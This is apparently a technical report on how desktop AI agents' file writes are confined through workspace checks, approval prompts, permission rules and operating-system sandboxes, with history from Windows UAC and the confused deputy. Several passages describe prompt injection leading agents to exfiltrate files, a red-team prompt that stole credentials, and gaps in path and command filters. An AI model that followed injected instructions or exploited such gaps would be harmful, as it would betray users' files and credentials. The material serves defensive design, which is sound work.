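# Workspace Limits and Approval Requests for File Writes by Desktop AI Agents

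## How a desktop agent comes to write a file

A desktop AI agent is software that runs on a person's own computer and uses a language model to do work there, such as rewriting a program or sorting a folder of invoices. Two widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are mainly for programmers; Anthropic's Claude Cowork is a similar product for office work. These agents need to change files to be useful, and without limits they can change any file their user can. Vendors rely on two main safeguards. They confine the agent's writes to a chosen folder, and they require the user's approval before certain actions. How well each safeguard works depends on which software applies it and when, so this section follows one write from the user's request to the disk.

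### From a sentence to a tool call

Suppose Ana keeps a sports club's website in a folder, `club-site`, on her laptop. She opens an agent in that folder and types "tidy this project and update its settings". The *agent program* she has opened, which much of the literature calls the harness, is an ordinary application. The model usually runs elsewhere. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes Codex running on the laptop and its model running in the cloud. The agent program sends Ana's sentence to the model, along with descriptions of the tools the model may use.

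The model cannot touch the laptop. It produces text, and when a task requires an action it emits a *tool call*, a structured request to edit a file, say, or to run a command. Each call, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lays out, has an identifier, the name of a tool and an input. Ana's sentence might lead to these two (the tool names are made up):

```
{"id": "call_07", "name": "edit_file",
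 "input": {"path": "/home/ana/club-site/settings.yaml",
           "old_text": "season: 2025",
           "new_text": "season: 2026"}}

{"id": "call_08", "name": "run_command",
 "input": {"command": "npm run clean"}}
```

The agent program carries out the call and sends the result back, and the model then emits another call or ends with an answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a simple loop that continues as long as the model keeps stopping to request a tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a session can run to hundreds of rounds. In Ana's case, the model chose all of the actions after she typed seven words.

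### Two routes to the disk

The edit to `settings.yaml` goes through a *built-in file tool*: a read, write or edit function that belongs to the agent program itself. The call names one file and gives the exact change. Before anything happens, the agent program can compare the path with its rules and then make the edit, refuse it, or put the question to Ana, perhaps with the old and new text side by side. (There is one complication. A *symbolic link* is a file-system entry that points to another file or folder, so a path that seems to lie inside `club-site` may lead out of it. The agent program has to follow the link before it checks the path, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns.)

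`npm run clean` is a *shell command*, a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter (the shell), which can start any program on the computer. The agent program has only this text, not a list of the files the command will affect. npm, a tool for managing JavaScript projects, looks up "clean" in one of the project's files and runs whatever command it finds there, which may delete one folder of temporary files or do something much broader. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although a user who approves it approves everything in the script. They also describe how many different commands can delete the same file, so a rule against one of them leaves the others available. An agent program could read the script first, but a script can start further programs and pick its targets while it runs, so reading it only helps some of the time.

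Vendors can't easily drop the shell, because built-in file tools cover a fixed list of operations. An agent needs the shell to run tests, build software or do anything else that isn't on the list. Some researchers favour agents whose only tool is a shell.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent program to an operating system's kernel, the core that handles programs' requests for files and devices. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests that a program can make to the kernel. The comparison works well for built-in file tools but badly for shell commands, because the agent program's main chance to intervene comes before the command starts. Once npm is running, for example, it and any programs it starts send their writes straight to the real kernel, and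 the agent program gets back little more than what the command prints.

An agent can also write files through smaller routes. Claude Code starts helper processes, such as local connectors to other software, which run with the user's full access, according to Anthropic's documentation of the product's sandbox.

### What Ana's account can change

The operating system makes the same check however an agent writes a file. A running program is a *process*, and each process belongs to a user account. When a process tries to open a file for writing, the operating system compares that account with the file's permissions. On Windows, as Wiesen explains, the process has a token that defines its identity and privileges. The file or folder has an *access control list* (ACL), which lists what each account may do with it. macOS and Linux keep an owner and a set of permissions for each file.

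A process normally passes its identity to any process it starts. So the agent program, the shell, npm and the script that npm runs all act as Ana, and a deletion by the script counts the same in this check as a deletion by Ana herself. Wiesen writes that unrestricted Codex "can do everything the user can do".

That "everything" takes in four rather different kinds of target:

| Target | Examples | Can Ana's account change it? | What an unwanted write can do |
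|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the project folder | Web pages, images, `settings.yaml`, the project's version history | Yes | Destroy work in progress; alter files that steer other programs |
| Other personal files | Documents, photos, other projects | Yes | Destroy things that have no connection with the task |
| Credentials and start-up files in the home folder | Login keys, the script that a shell runs when it opens, the agent program's own settings | Yes | Lock Ana out, let somebody else in, or change what runs next time |
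| System folders and the registry | Installed programs, operating-system files, Windows settings | Mostly only with administrator rights | Break the computer or weaken its security |

Only system folders have much protection. The *registry*, the Windows database of settings for the system and for each user, is only partly protected, because one part of it belongs to Ana's account and her programs write to it all the time. Registry keys have ACLs, as files do, but they are not files in folders, so an agent would normally change one through a shell command rather than a built-in file tool.

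Start-up files deserve extra caution because a write to one may do nothing at first and take effect days later, in a process that nobody is watching and that no longer has any limits. Anthropic's documentation lists shell start-up files, programs in the folders that the shell searches, and Claude Code's own settings file as places where a command could widen its own access on the next run.

The simplest rule, letting the agent write anywhere in the project folder and nowhere else, would allow some harmful writes and block some legitimate ones. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which agents had overwritten credential files or changed the editor's security settings inside the project folder. Many writes outside it are legitimate, because package managers install into shared folders and people work across several directories at once. In Ana's request, "its settings" most likely means `settings.yaml`,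 but a model could take the phrase to cover the configuration of her code editor, which sits in her home folder and affects all her other projects.

### Where unwanted writes come from

A misreading of that sort is a model error, and real model errors have been worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, he said, Codex was running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redirecting the variable that holds the home folder's location, and by "an honest mistake" deleted the home folder instead. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said this should not happen even in the unprotected mode and that it was adding safeguards. Office work carries the same risk. Tom's Hardware's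 *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber pages, but had a copy on Dropbox.

Other unwanted writes begin with *prompt injection*, in which the model wrongly treats text in a file, page or message as an instruction. Anthropic describes a report in which a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and sent other files from the folder to an attacker's account. That case involved reading and sending files, but injected text can also contain instructions to write them. Zhong and colleagues mention injected text that led an agent to give an attacker persistent access to the machine.

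Users can also cause harmful file changes. In another of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted most of the project. An attacker can also exploit a user's carelessness. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic had a researcher email an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to collect credentials and send them out. The employee ran it. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 trials of the prompt. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft.

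Better models help, but they probably won't make such limits unnecessary. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to take destructive actions. Anthropic agrees that failures are becoming rarer, but argues that capable models are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. People also give capable models more access, so each failure can do more damage. This seems right for files, since even a rare mistake can permanently delete a home folder that has no backup.

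### Limits, questions, and what enforces them

The *workspace* is the folder, including its subfolders, in which the agent may write without asking. Ana's is `club-site`. In practice the workspace is usually slightly larger. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in Codex it also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. A user can add other folders where the agent may write, called *writable roots*. A *protected path* is a file or folder that the rules bar the agent from changing, or let it change only with approval, even if it lies inside the workspace. For instance, Codex treats as read-only a project's `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history.

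An *approval request* is a question to the user before one particular action. When an action falls outside the rules, the agent program can either refuse it or *escalate* it, which means turning it into an approval request. By default, Codex escalates edits outside the workspace, so Ana would get a request about her editor's configuration and could decline it. But each request takes some of her attention, and people who answer a great many of them stop reading closely, which is called *approval fatigue*. Some products therefore let a second AI model, called a *reviewer model*, decide in the user's place.

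A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a process and its child processes can do. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox limits what the agent can do, while a separate approval policy determines when it must ask first. A user can turn off all approval requests and keep the sandbox, in which case a write outside its limits fails. If the user turns off both, a tool call can write to the home folder without approval or sandbox restrictions.

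With *application-level enforcement*, the agent program checks a limit before it acts. It can check an exact path when the model calls a built-in file tool, but it has only a line of text to check when the model calls the shell. With *operating-system-level enforcement*, the operating system applies the limit to every attempted write, whichever program makes it. A process passes its restrictions to its children, much as it passes on its identity. If Ana's shell starts with permission to write only in `club-site`, npm and the script behind "clean" can't write anywhere else either, and nobody needs to work out beforehand what the command will do. Another arrangement runs the agent's commands in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and gives that machine access only to the chosen folder. Claude Cowork works roughly this way.

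A product can have more than one of these limits and still leave a gap. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's own users, warns that a control on one route to the files does not automatically cover the other. In Claude Code, permission rules inside the agent program control the built-in file tools and can also stop a shell command before it starts. The operating-system sandbox restricts shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in file tools. The sandbox is off by default, as Anthropic's documentation states, so a user who has never opened its settings probably has only application-level enforcement.

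None of these limits protects a file that the agent has permission to change. If `npm run clean` deletes the only copies of the club's team photos from inside `club-site`, a workspace check at any level will allow the deletion. *Staging* addresses this case by keeping the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them.

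## Before AI agents: consent prompts and confined programs, 2007 to 2021

Programs with more access than they needed were a problem long before any of them used a language model. Before 2007, most Windows users worked from an administrator account, so any program they opened could write to system files and the registry, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*. Microsoft first responded by asking users for permission. Apple and the developers of desktop Linux later got permission without asking a separate question.

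### A prompt before system changes

Software had come to depend on administrator rights, often for no good reason. Russinovich gives an example in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*. Windows XP treated changing the time zone the same as changing the system clock, which security protocols rely on, so companies made travelling employees administrators just to keep their calendars right.

Windows Vista (2007) introduced *User Account Control* (UAC). When an administrator logs on, Vista creates two identities, one with ordinary rights and one with administrator rights, and starts programs with the ordinary one. An installer that needs to write to system folders or change machine-wide settings has to request administrator rights. Vista then fades the screen, switches to a separate desktop that other programs can't draw on, and shows the program's name and publisher with Continue and Cancel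 buttons. If the user cancels, the program gets an "access denied" error.

Vista handled some writes without a prompt. Many old programs saved their settings in system folders, and Vista redirected those writes to a private area in the user's folder. The programs then read their files from there and worked normally, leaving the system folders unchanged.

The UAC prompt gives users much less control over file writes than it seems to. Microsoft describes each approval as specific to one process, so a user who approves an installer approves every write that the installer then makes. Russinovich points out that the dialog identifies the program but not what it will do. UAC also does not protect personal files. Russinovich notes in a later article, *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, that malware with only ordinary rights can still delete all of a user's data.

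Russinovich therefore calls these approvals a convenience and not a security boundary. They were meant to make ordinary rights bearable for everyday work, which would push developers to write programs that needed nothing more. By that standard UAC did well. In the 2008 post *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reports that the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. (A session ran from logon to logoff, or for 24 hours.) Fathi thought part of the decline in prompts came from people installing less software as their machines got older.

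### What people did with the prompts

But Fathi found that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update, and worried that people were approving out of habit. In a laboratory study at Microsoft, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because even a careful user will approve nearly every prompt if nearly every prompt comes from a program they meant to run. A better measure would be how often people approve requests they should have refused, but Fathi doesn't report it. The 13% is stronger evidence, although Fathi doesn't say how many people took part. Redesigned dialogs raised it to 83% in Microsoft's own tests, so unclear wording probably caused much of the problem. But a person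 who can explain a prompt may still answer it wrongly.

Windows also showed too many prompts, and Windows itself caused about 40% of them. For Windows 7, Microsoft compared two groups of people using a pre-release version. One group got a prompt for every system-level change, as in Vista. The other got prompts only when programs tried to make changes, and none when users changed Windows settings themselves. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. They saw more than two in about one session in 6.7 with the Vista setting, and in one in 24 with the quieter one. DeVaan found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often Microsoft's security software removed malware.

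This last result suggests that the additional prompts added little protection, but DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups, and infections may have been too rare for a short trial to reveal a difference. Microsoft made the quieter setting the default, and Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains the choice as a way to let people concentrate on the remaining prompts.

Two smaller decisions from this period bear directly on agents. Users had asked since the Vista trials for a list of programs that would never cause a prompt. Microsoft refused because an installer, which needed one approval anyway, could use that approval to add its own program to the list, and the developer would then have no reason to fix the program. The second decision concerned the level of UAC prompting, which a program could lower without the user's knowledge in the Windows 7 trial version. DeVaan at first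 defended this, arguing that harmful software would already have to be running. After many objections, Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that any change to the level would need confirmation, and compared this to entering an old password before choosing a new one.

### The confused deputy

More careful prompts would still leave a trusted program with all of its access once the user had approved it. The standard account of this danger long predates Vista. A *confused deputy* is a program that has more access than the person instructing it and ends up using that access on the person's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

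Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own folder, so the operating system let it write anywhere in that folder, which also contained the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills.

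Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could block debugging output to its own folder, but some customers might have legitimate access to that folder, and its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. The compiler could block the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each write, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. By then, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

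Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references to files that also carry permission to use them. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and each customer would pass it another for the output file. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to pass, and the compiler would not have to check file names. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capability systems are fundamentally different from access control systems, not just another way of writing down access lists.

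An agent fits Hardy's description because it has all of Ana's access and may take a file name from a web page whose author has none of that access. An approval request helps if Ana notices that the name is wrong. If the agent had a capability for only the right file, it couldn't write to the wrong one.

### Choosing a file as the permission

Apple introduced the App Sandbox for the Mac in 2011. It gives each confined program a private folder called a container, and without further permissions the program can't reach the user's documents. In a talk to developers that year, *App Sandbox and the Mac App Store*, Krstić used the Tymshare compiler to explain why programs should separate their privileges.

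Suppose Ana opens a confined text editor and picks Open from the menu. macOS uses a process separate from the editor to display the panel that lists her files. When she selects `minutes.txt`, macOS extends the editor's sandbox to include that file, as Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* describes. If she cancels, the editor gets no new access. The editor can't make the selection for her, because macOS doesn't let confined programs simulate a user's input in these panels, according to Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*. Ana had to pick a file anyway, so giving permission takes no extra click or decision.

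Selecting a folder grants access to everything in it, including nested folders. Access normally ends when the program quits, unless the program has stored a special bookmark to the file. Any helper the program starts in the ordinary way inherits its restrictions, and Krstić told developers there was no way to opt out.

On Linux, Flatpak distributes programs that run in a sandbox. These programs can make requests through *portals*, which are services outside the sandbox. One portal shows a file chooser and gives the program access to whatever the user selects. Portals have become a common standard on Linux desktops, according to Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals*. GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) argues that direct questions about permissions interrupt people's work and "tend to be dismissed without much thought", so portals avoid yes/no questions wherever they can. They also record earlier decisions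 to avoid repeating a request. The argument fits what Fathi found in Vista, although neither Apple nor GNOME supports it with comparable measurements.

Confined programs have trouble when they need a file that the user did not pick. Krstić gives the example of a program that saves safely by writing the new version to a temporary file beside the old one and then swapping them. macOS blocks the temporary file because the user never selected it. Apple handled this case with a system function that supplies an approved temporary location.

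Projects made of many linked files were harder to handle. On an Apple mailing list, one developer warned that opening an old document might mean asking the user for access "possibly thousands of times". McBride (2012), in *Suggestions for handling old document files with file paths in a sandbox*, called this ridiculous and observed that Apple had not confined Xcode, its own programming tool. McBride's solution was to request an exception that gave the program access to the whole file system. In a later forum thread, *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*, another developer asked whether the user could approve a list of files together, and learned that the user would still have to specify them. Apple does provide for some of these cases by letting a project file carry bookmarks to the files it refers to, and by letting a program declare that certain types of file belong together.

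### Guarding folders against unlisted programs

Microsoft added *Controlled Folder Access* to a trial version of Windows 10 in June 2017 (Segarra, 2017). Ransomware, which encrypts people's documents so that attackers can demand payment for their release, was in the news at the time. The feature lets only trusted programs change files in folders such as Documents and Pictures, and users can add other folders. When any other program tries to change a protected file, Windows blocks the change and notifies the user, who can then add the program to the allowed list.

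Controlled folder access doesn't ask the user beforehand, and in most cases the user never has to think about it. Microsoft's *Protect important folders with controlled folder access* explains that Windows automatically trusts a program if it is widely used and has never behaved maliciously. The user can't easily review those decisions because the Windows Security app doesn't list the automatically trusted programs. The feature is off by default because, according to the British consumer organisation Which?, it sometimes stops legitimate programs from saving their files.

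Controlled Folder Access works well against an unknown program that starts rewriting photographs, but much less well against a trusted program that does the wrong thing. If Ana keeps `club-site` in Documents and allows her agent program to write there, the program can also write to her other documents there. The feature cannot record that she meant to allow only one folder and one task. Hardy's compiler would have passed the check too, because everyone at Tymshare trusted it.

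### Programs whose needs nobody can list

Microsoft twice faced the hardest case, a program that can run any script someone gives it. For this reason, it left the command prompt out of the parts of Windows 7 that could gain administrator rights without asking the user. Controlled Folder Access likewise doesn't trust PowerShell, a newer Windows command interpreter, unless someone adds it to the allowed programs. The name of either program is almost no guide to what it will do, and the same is true of an agent program.

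The App Sandbox depends on the developer knowing what the program is for. Krstić advised developers to start with the fewest permissions possible, run the program, see what macOS blocked, and add only the permissions that a visible feature required. This advice suits a music player, but an agent's developer can't follow it very far because a user may ask for a website today and a tax spreadsheet tomorrow.

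Permission by file choice also assumes that a person is choosing. According to *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments*, a command-line tool can't display an open panel, so a windowed program has to get the permission and pass it along. Ana's agent could do this once, by having her select `club-site` when she starts. It would then have nearly the workspace she wants, but without any protected paths. It would still have to ask her again whenever a package manager needed to write to a shared folder elsewhere. Apple offers a setting called Full Disk Access for programs that need files all over the disk, such as backup tools, but this would again give the agent access to her other projects and personal documents.

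## 2024 to 2025: Checks made by the agent program itself

An agent program with access to Ana's whole home folder can limit itself to part of it. When the model requests an edit, the agent program carries it out, so developers can add a check before the edit. The desktop agents that spread in 2024 and 2025 relied heavily on such checks. Because the checks are ordinary code, they are more reliable limits than anything Ana could type to the model. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the agent program allows.

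According to Anthropic, Claude Code can write only in the folder where the user started it and in that folder's subfolders, unless the user explicitly permits more. To apply this rule, the agent program has to work out whether a given file is inside a given folder, which is easier to get wrong than it looks.

### Is this file in that folder?

Suppose Ana keeps this year's paid work in a folder called `work` and last year's in `work-old`, right beside it. She starts an agent in `work`, and the model asks to edit `../work-old/invoices.csv`, where the two dots mean "the folder above". A sound check has four steps:

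```
workspace           /home/ana/work
path in the call    ../work-old/invoices.csv

1. make absolute    /home/ana/work/../work-old/invoices.csv
2. remove ".."      /home/ana/work-old/invoices.csv
3. compare parts    home = home, ana = ana, work-old ≠ work
4. decide           outside the workspace: ask or refuse
```

The agent program first puts the current folder in front of any path that doesn't start at the top of the disk. It then removes each `..` along with the folder name before it. Finally, it compares whole folder names. A path with parts p₁, …, pₘ lies in a workspace with parts w₁, …, wₙ if m ≥ n and pᵢ = wᵢ for every i from 1 to n. Here the third parts differ, so the file is outside the workspace.

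A programmer might instead test whether the path starts with the text `/home/ana/work`. `/home/ana/work-old/invoices.csv` passes that test, so the agent would get access to last year's invoices. The order of the steps also matters, because before the second step the path's first three parts are `home`, `ana` and `work`, and even a comparison by whole names would let it through.

Windows paths need to be converted before matching, because Windows uses backslashes and normally treats `Work` and `work` as the same name. Claude Code rewrites `C:\Users\alice` as `/c/Users/alice`. *Permissions*, the manual for the open-source coding agent OpenCode, describes changing backslashes to forward slashes and ignoring case on Windows.

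All of this is a *lexical* check, meaning it uses only the text of the path and doesn't read the disk. So it can't detect a symbolic link that leads out of the folder, or a change to the files between the check and the write.

### Allowed folders and roots

The same check appears in software that works alongside agent programs. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent program use tools from other software. The agent program is the *client*, and the program that offers the tools is the *server*. The server is often another process on the user's own computer.

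One of the protocol's example servers provides tools for reading, creating, moving and searching files. A Model Context Protocol guide explains how to add it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, which then asks the user to approve every action. The server also keeps a list of allowed folders and checks each requested path against it. Ana can set the list by naming `/home/ana/work` in the command that starts the server.

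This server had the `work-old` bug. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records that versions before 2025.7.1 could give access to files outside the allowed folders if the files' paths began with the same text as an allowed folder's path. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it as high severity, at 7.3 out of 10. The flaw only affected people whose folders were named like Ana's, but many people name their backups that way.

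The client can also set the allowed folders by sending a list of *roots*, which are folder addresses. It can send a new list whenever the user opens a different project. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's manual, explains that roots from the client completely replace the folders in the start-up command. So if Ana starts the server with `work` and the client later sends her home folder as a root, the server will accept requests for any file in her home folder.

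The roots a client sends specify where the server should work, but they don't enforce that limit. The file-system server checks paths against the roots because its programmers wrote that check. Another server could ignore the roots, and because it runs under Ana's account, the operating system would let it write to any file she can change.

Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2024) said that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate", which left unclear whether those boundaries were enforced. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* (2024) is much clearer. It explains that the specification says servers "SHOULD respect" the boundaries, rather than "MUST enforce" them, because the client can't control the server's code. It recommends roots for preventing accidents with trusted servers, and file permissions or a sandbox for security.

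The current Model Context Protocol specification calls roots informational guidance, and the July 2026 version deprecated them. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued for deprecation because few clients or servers used roots, servers didn't have to respect them, and better ways of passing a folder already existed. Van Gent also saw a small security gain, since roots reveal something to servers about how the user's files are arranged. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* states that nothing replaces the feature and advises developers to send the path with each tool call or put fixed folders in the server's own configuration, as Ana did with her start-up command.

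### Rules for particular files

A single boundary is often not precise enough. Ana may want the agent to edit everything in `work` except the `accounts` folder, or to ask her before it changes a contract. Several agent programs therefore let users write rules that specify a tool, a path pattern and an outcome. In Claude Code, for instance, `Edit(docs/**)` covers edits to anything in the `docs` folder, and the user can put it on the allow, ask or deny list.

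Agent programs resolve conflicting rules differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later one is more specific. OpenCode applies the last matching rule. Suppose Ana denies edits to `accounts` and then allows edits to `accounts/draft.csv`. OpenCode will let the agent edit the draft, and Claude Code won't. Claude Code's order is less flexible but safer where several people write the rules, because a later exception can't override a company's deny rule. OpenCode provides that protection through a separate layer of policies that can only refuse actions the rules would otherwise allow or send for approval.

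It is also easy to write a rule that protects nothing. Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` but never applies it, because the only path rules it checks for file permissions are those that begin with `Edit` or `Read`. A pattern that starts with a single slash is a relative path, so a rule about `/secrets/**` in Ana's personal settings refers to a folder inside Claude Code's own settings folder, not to one in her project. Anyone writing a deny rule for an important file should first test it by asking the agent to edit a harmless stand-in.

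According to Google's *Policy engine*, its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, turns all the arguments of a tool call into one string and tests the user's pattern against it. This is flexible, but the user has to write a pattern for `work` that doesn't also match its neighbour `work-old`.

### Filters on shell commands

Zed's *Tool Permissions*, from the makers of a code editor with a built-in agent, includes a table of what each rule checks. Rules for the tools that edit, delete, move and copy files check the file's path, while rules for the terminal tool check the text of the shell command. Rules that check command text are *command filters*.

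The simplest filter compares the start of the command with a list. Claude Code's filter now also splits chained shell commands into their parts and strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. An allow rule takes effect only if every part of the chain is acceptable, while a deny or ask rule takes effect if any part matches. Claude Code asks the user if it can't fully parse the command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

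By late October 2026, Claude Code also looked for file names in the command. In `npm test > results.txt`, the `>` sends the output to a file, and Claude Code checked that file against the rules for edits, as if the model had used the built-in tool. It did the same for a few familiar commands that name the files they change. OpenCode also tries to infer folders from the command, which the project describes as best-effort.

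These additions catch many ordinary cases, but the text of a command still doesn't determine which files will change, partly because the shell rewrites the text before running it. For example, `rm *.tmp` deletes whatever files in the current folder end in `.tmp` at that moment. A wildcard can also expand into a file name that looks like an option, such as `-delete`, so Claude Code asks before running `find` or `sort` with an unquoted wildcard.

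The larger reason, as with Ana's `npm run clean`, is that the command names a program but not what the program will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles software written in the Rust language but can also run scripts from packages that other people wrote. A malicious script could alter the user's shell start-up file.

A deny rule that misses a harmful command may let it run, while an allow rule that misses a harmless one only causes an unnecessary question for Ana. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program. A filter is therefore much safer as a short list of permitted commands, with a question for everything else, than as a long list of forbidden ones. Claude Code asks about unmatched commands by default.

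Rules that permit commands can still be too broad. Anthropic points out that a rule allowing `devbox run *`, which starts commands inside a prepared programming environment, also allows a deletion command after `run`. Approval requests can produce similarly broad rules. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace a word in one file outside the project. Codex showed a short script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, but the offer didn't specify a file.

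### Six agent programs compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the default safeguards of six widely used agent programs. The two middle columns below cover writes through built-in file tools, and the last two cover shell commands.

| Agent program | Write inside the project | Write outside it | Filter rules supplied | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Off by default |
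| Codex CLI | Allow | Refuse | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | 75 | Off by default |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask | Refuse | 122 | Off by default |

("Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent program can offer to run it again outside.)

Codex and Cursor let the agent edit the project freely and rely on the operating system to contain its commands. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot ask for approval of each change and make the sandbox optional. OpenCode has the least restrictive defaults, with free edits inside the project, no sandbox and only ten filter rules. The number of rules is a poor guide to safety because a rule may permit commands as well as forbid them. It is a better guide to the labour involved, as Codex uses 4,700 lines of code for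 its 120 rules and Copilot 5,600 for its 122.

Several entries no longer match what the vendors describe. The biggest change is in OpenCode. By late November 2026, its default policy asked for approval only before reading certain files that often hold passwords. It allowed every other action without a prompt, including shell commands and edits outside the project. Unless OpenCode has added a sandbox, its agent can now write anywhere the user can until the user adds a rule restricting it.

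Codex's rule is less strict than the table suggests. In May 2026, OpenAI described Codex as asking before it edits files outside the workspace, rather than refusing to edit them. OpenAI also recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control, so it recommends "allow" only where the user has a good chance of undoing a bad edit.

By June 2026, Cursor required approval for changes to configuration files, such as the workspace's settings, according to a copy of its security page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). It wrote other edits to disk at once, and warned that a program that reloads changed files automatically might run them before the user had looked. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, dates a new default mode called Auto-review to the same month. In this mode, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a classifier model reviews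 any shell command that needs to write outside the workspace and any command that the agent wants to repeat outside the sandbox. Cursor describes the classifier and its lists of permitted commands as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

Claude Code's "ask" entry describes only the mode in which it asks the user to approve each change. Another mode automatically approves edits in the working folder and a fixed set of file commands, including `mv` and `rm`. Gemini CLI's entry is still broadly right, but its optional sandbox is no longer limited to the Docker container that Zhong and colleagues list. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* also describes profiles that restrict writes using macOS's own sandbox.

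### What the agent program knows, and what it doesn't

Checks in the agent program have an advantage over the consent prompts of Windows Vista. When the model calls a built-in file tool, Ana can approve one edit to one file instead of everything a program might go on to do.

The agent program can also explain a request to Ana and pass her answer to the model. Claude Code adds plain-language descriptions to complex commands. If Ana refuses an action, she can attach a comment such as "use the copy in `drafts`", which the model receives as the reason for the refusal before it continues. When an operating system blocks a write, it usually returns only an error code, so the model has to guess what the user would have preferred.

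This kind of check also works almost anywhere, because comparing paths needs no special support from the operating system. The University of Vermont guide noted in August 2026 that Claude Code's built-in sandbox wasn't available on native Windows, although its permission rules were. OpenAI warns that the Codex sandbox may not work on Linux inside a container such as Docker if the container blocks functions the sandbox needs.

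The agent program controls only what passes through it. Ana can block all calls to an MCP server's tools, but once she allows a call, she depends on that server's code. Claude Code also supports extensions called mods. On a personal account with no company-managed settings, a mod can approve an action that one of Ana's deny rules blocks.

The most serious gap in these checks is that they can miss file access by programs the agent starts. Claude Code's file rules now cover its built-in tools, the file commands it recognises and the targets of redirections. They do not cover a Python or Node script that opens files itself, and agents often write and run such scripts. Anthropic directs users to the operating-system sandbox if they need a limit on every process.

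## 2025: The operating system enforces the workspace on macOS and Linux

When a script opens files itself, the agent program can't check the paths, but the operating system still handles every write. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both began enforcing the workspace limit through the operating system. OpenAI went first, with the command-line version of Codex it released in April. Willison found that on a Mac it ran commands through `sandbox-exec`, and called this part of macOS "grossly under-documented". Anthropic then built a sandbox for Claude Code which, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, covers both the command and any script or program it starts.

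In both products, the agent program writes a policy, such as "write only in `club-site`", and has the operating system start the command under it. Every process the command starts gets the same policy, and none can remove it. macOS has one mechanism that covers both files and the network, while on Linux developers have to combine several.

### Seatbelt on macOS

*Seatbelt* is the framework underneath Apple's App Sandbox. It reads a *profile*, a list of rules about what a process may do. According to Matin's *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (2025), Apple documents the format so poorly that OpenAI's developers worked largely from the profiles of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome.

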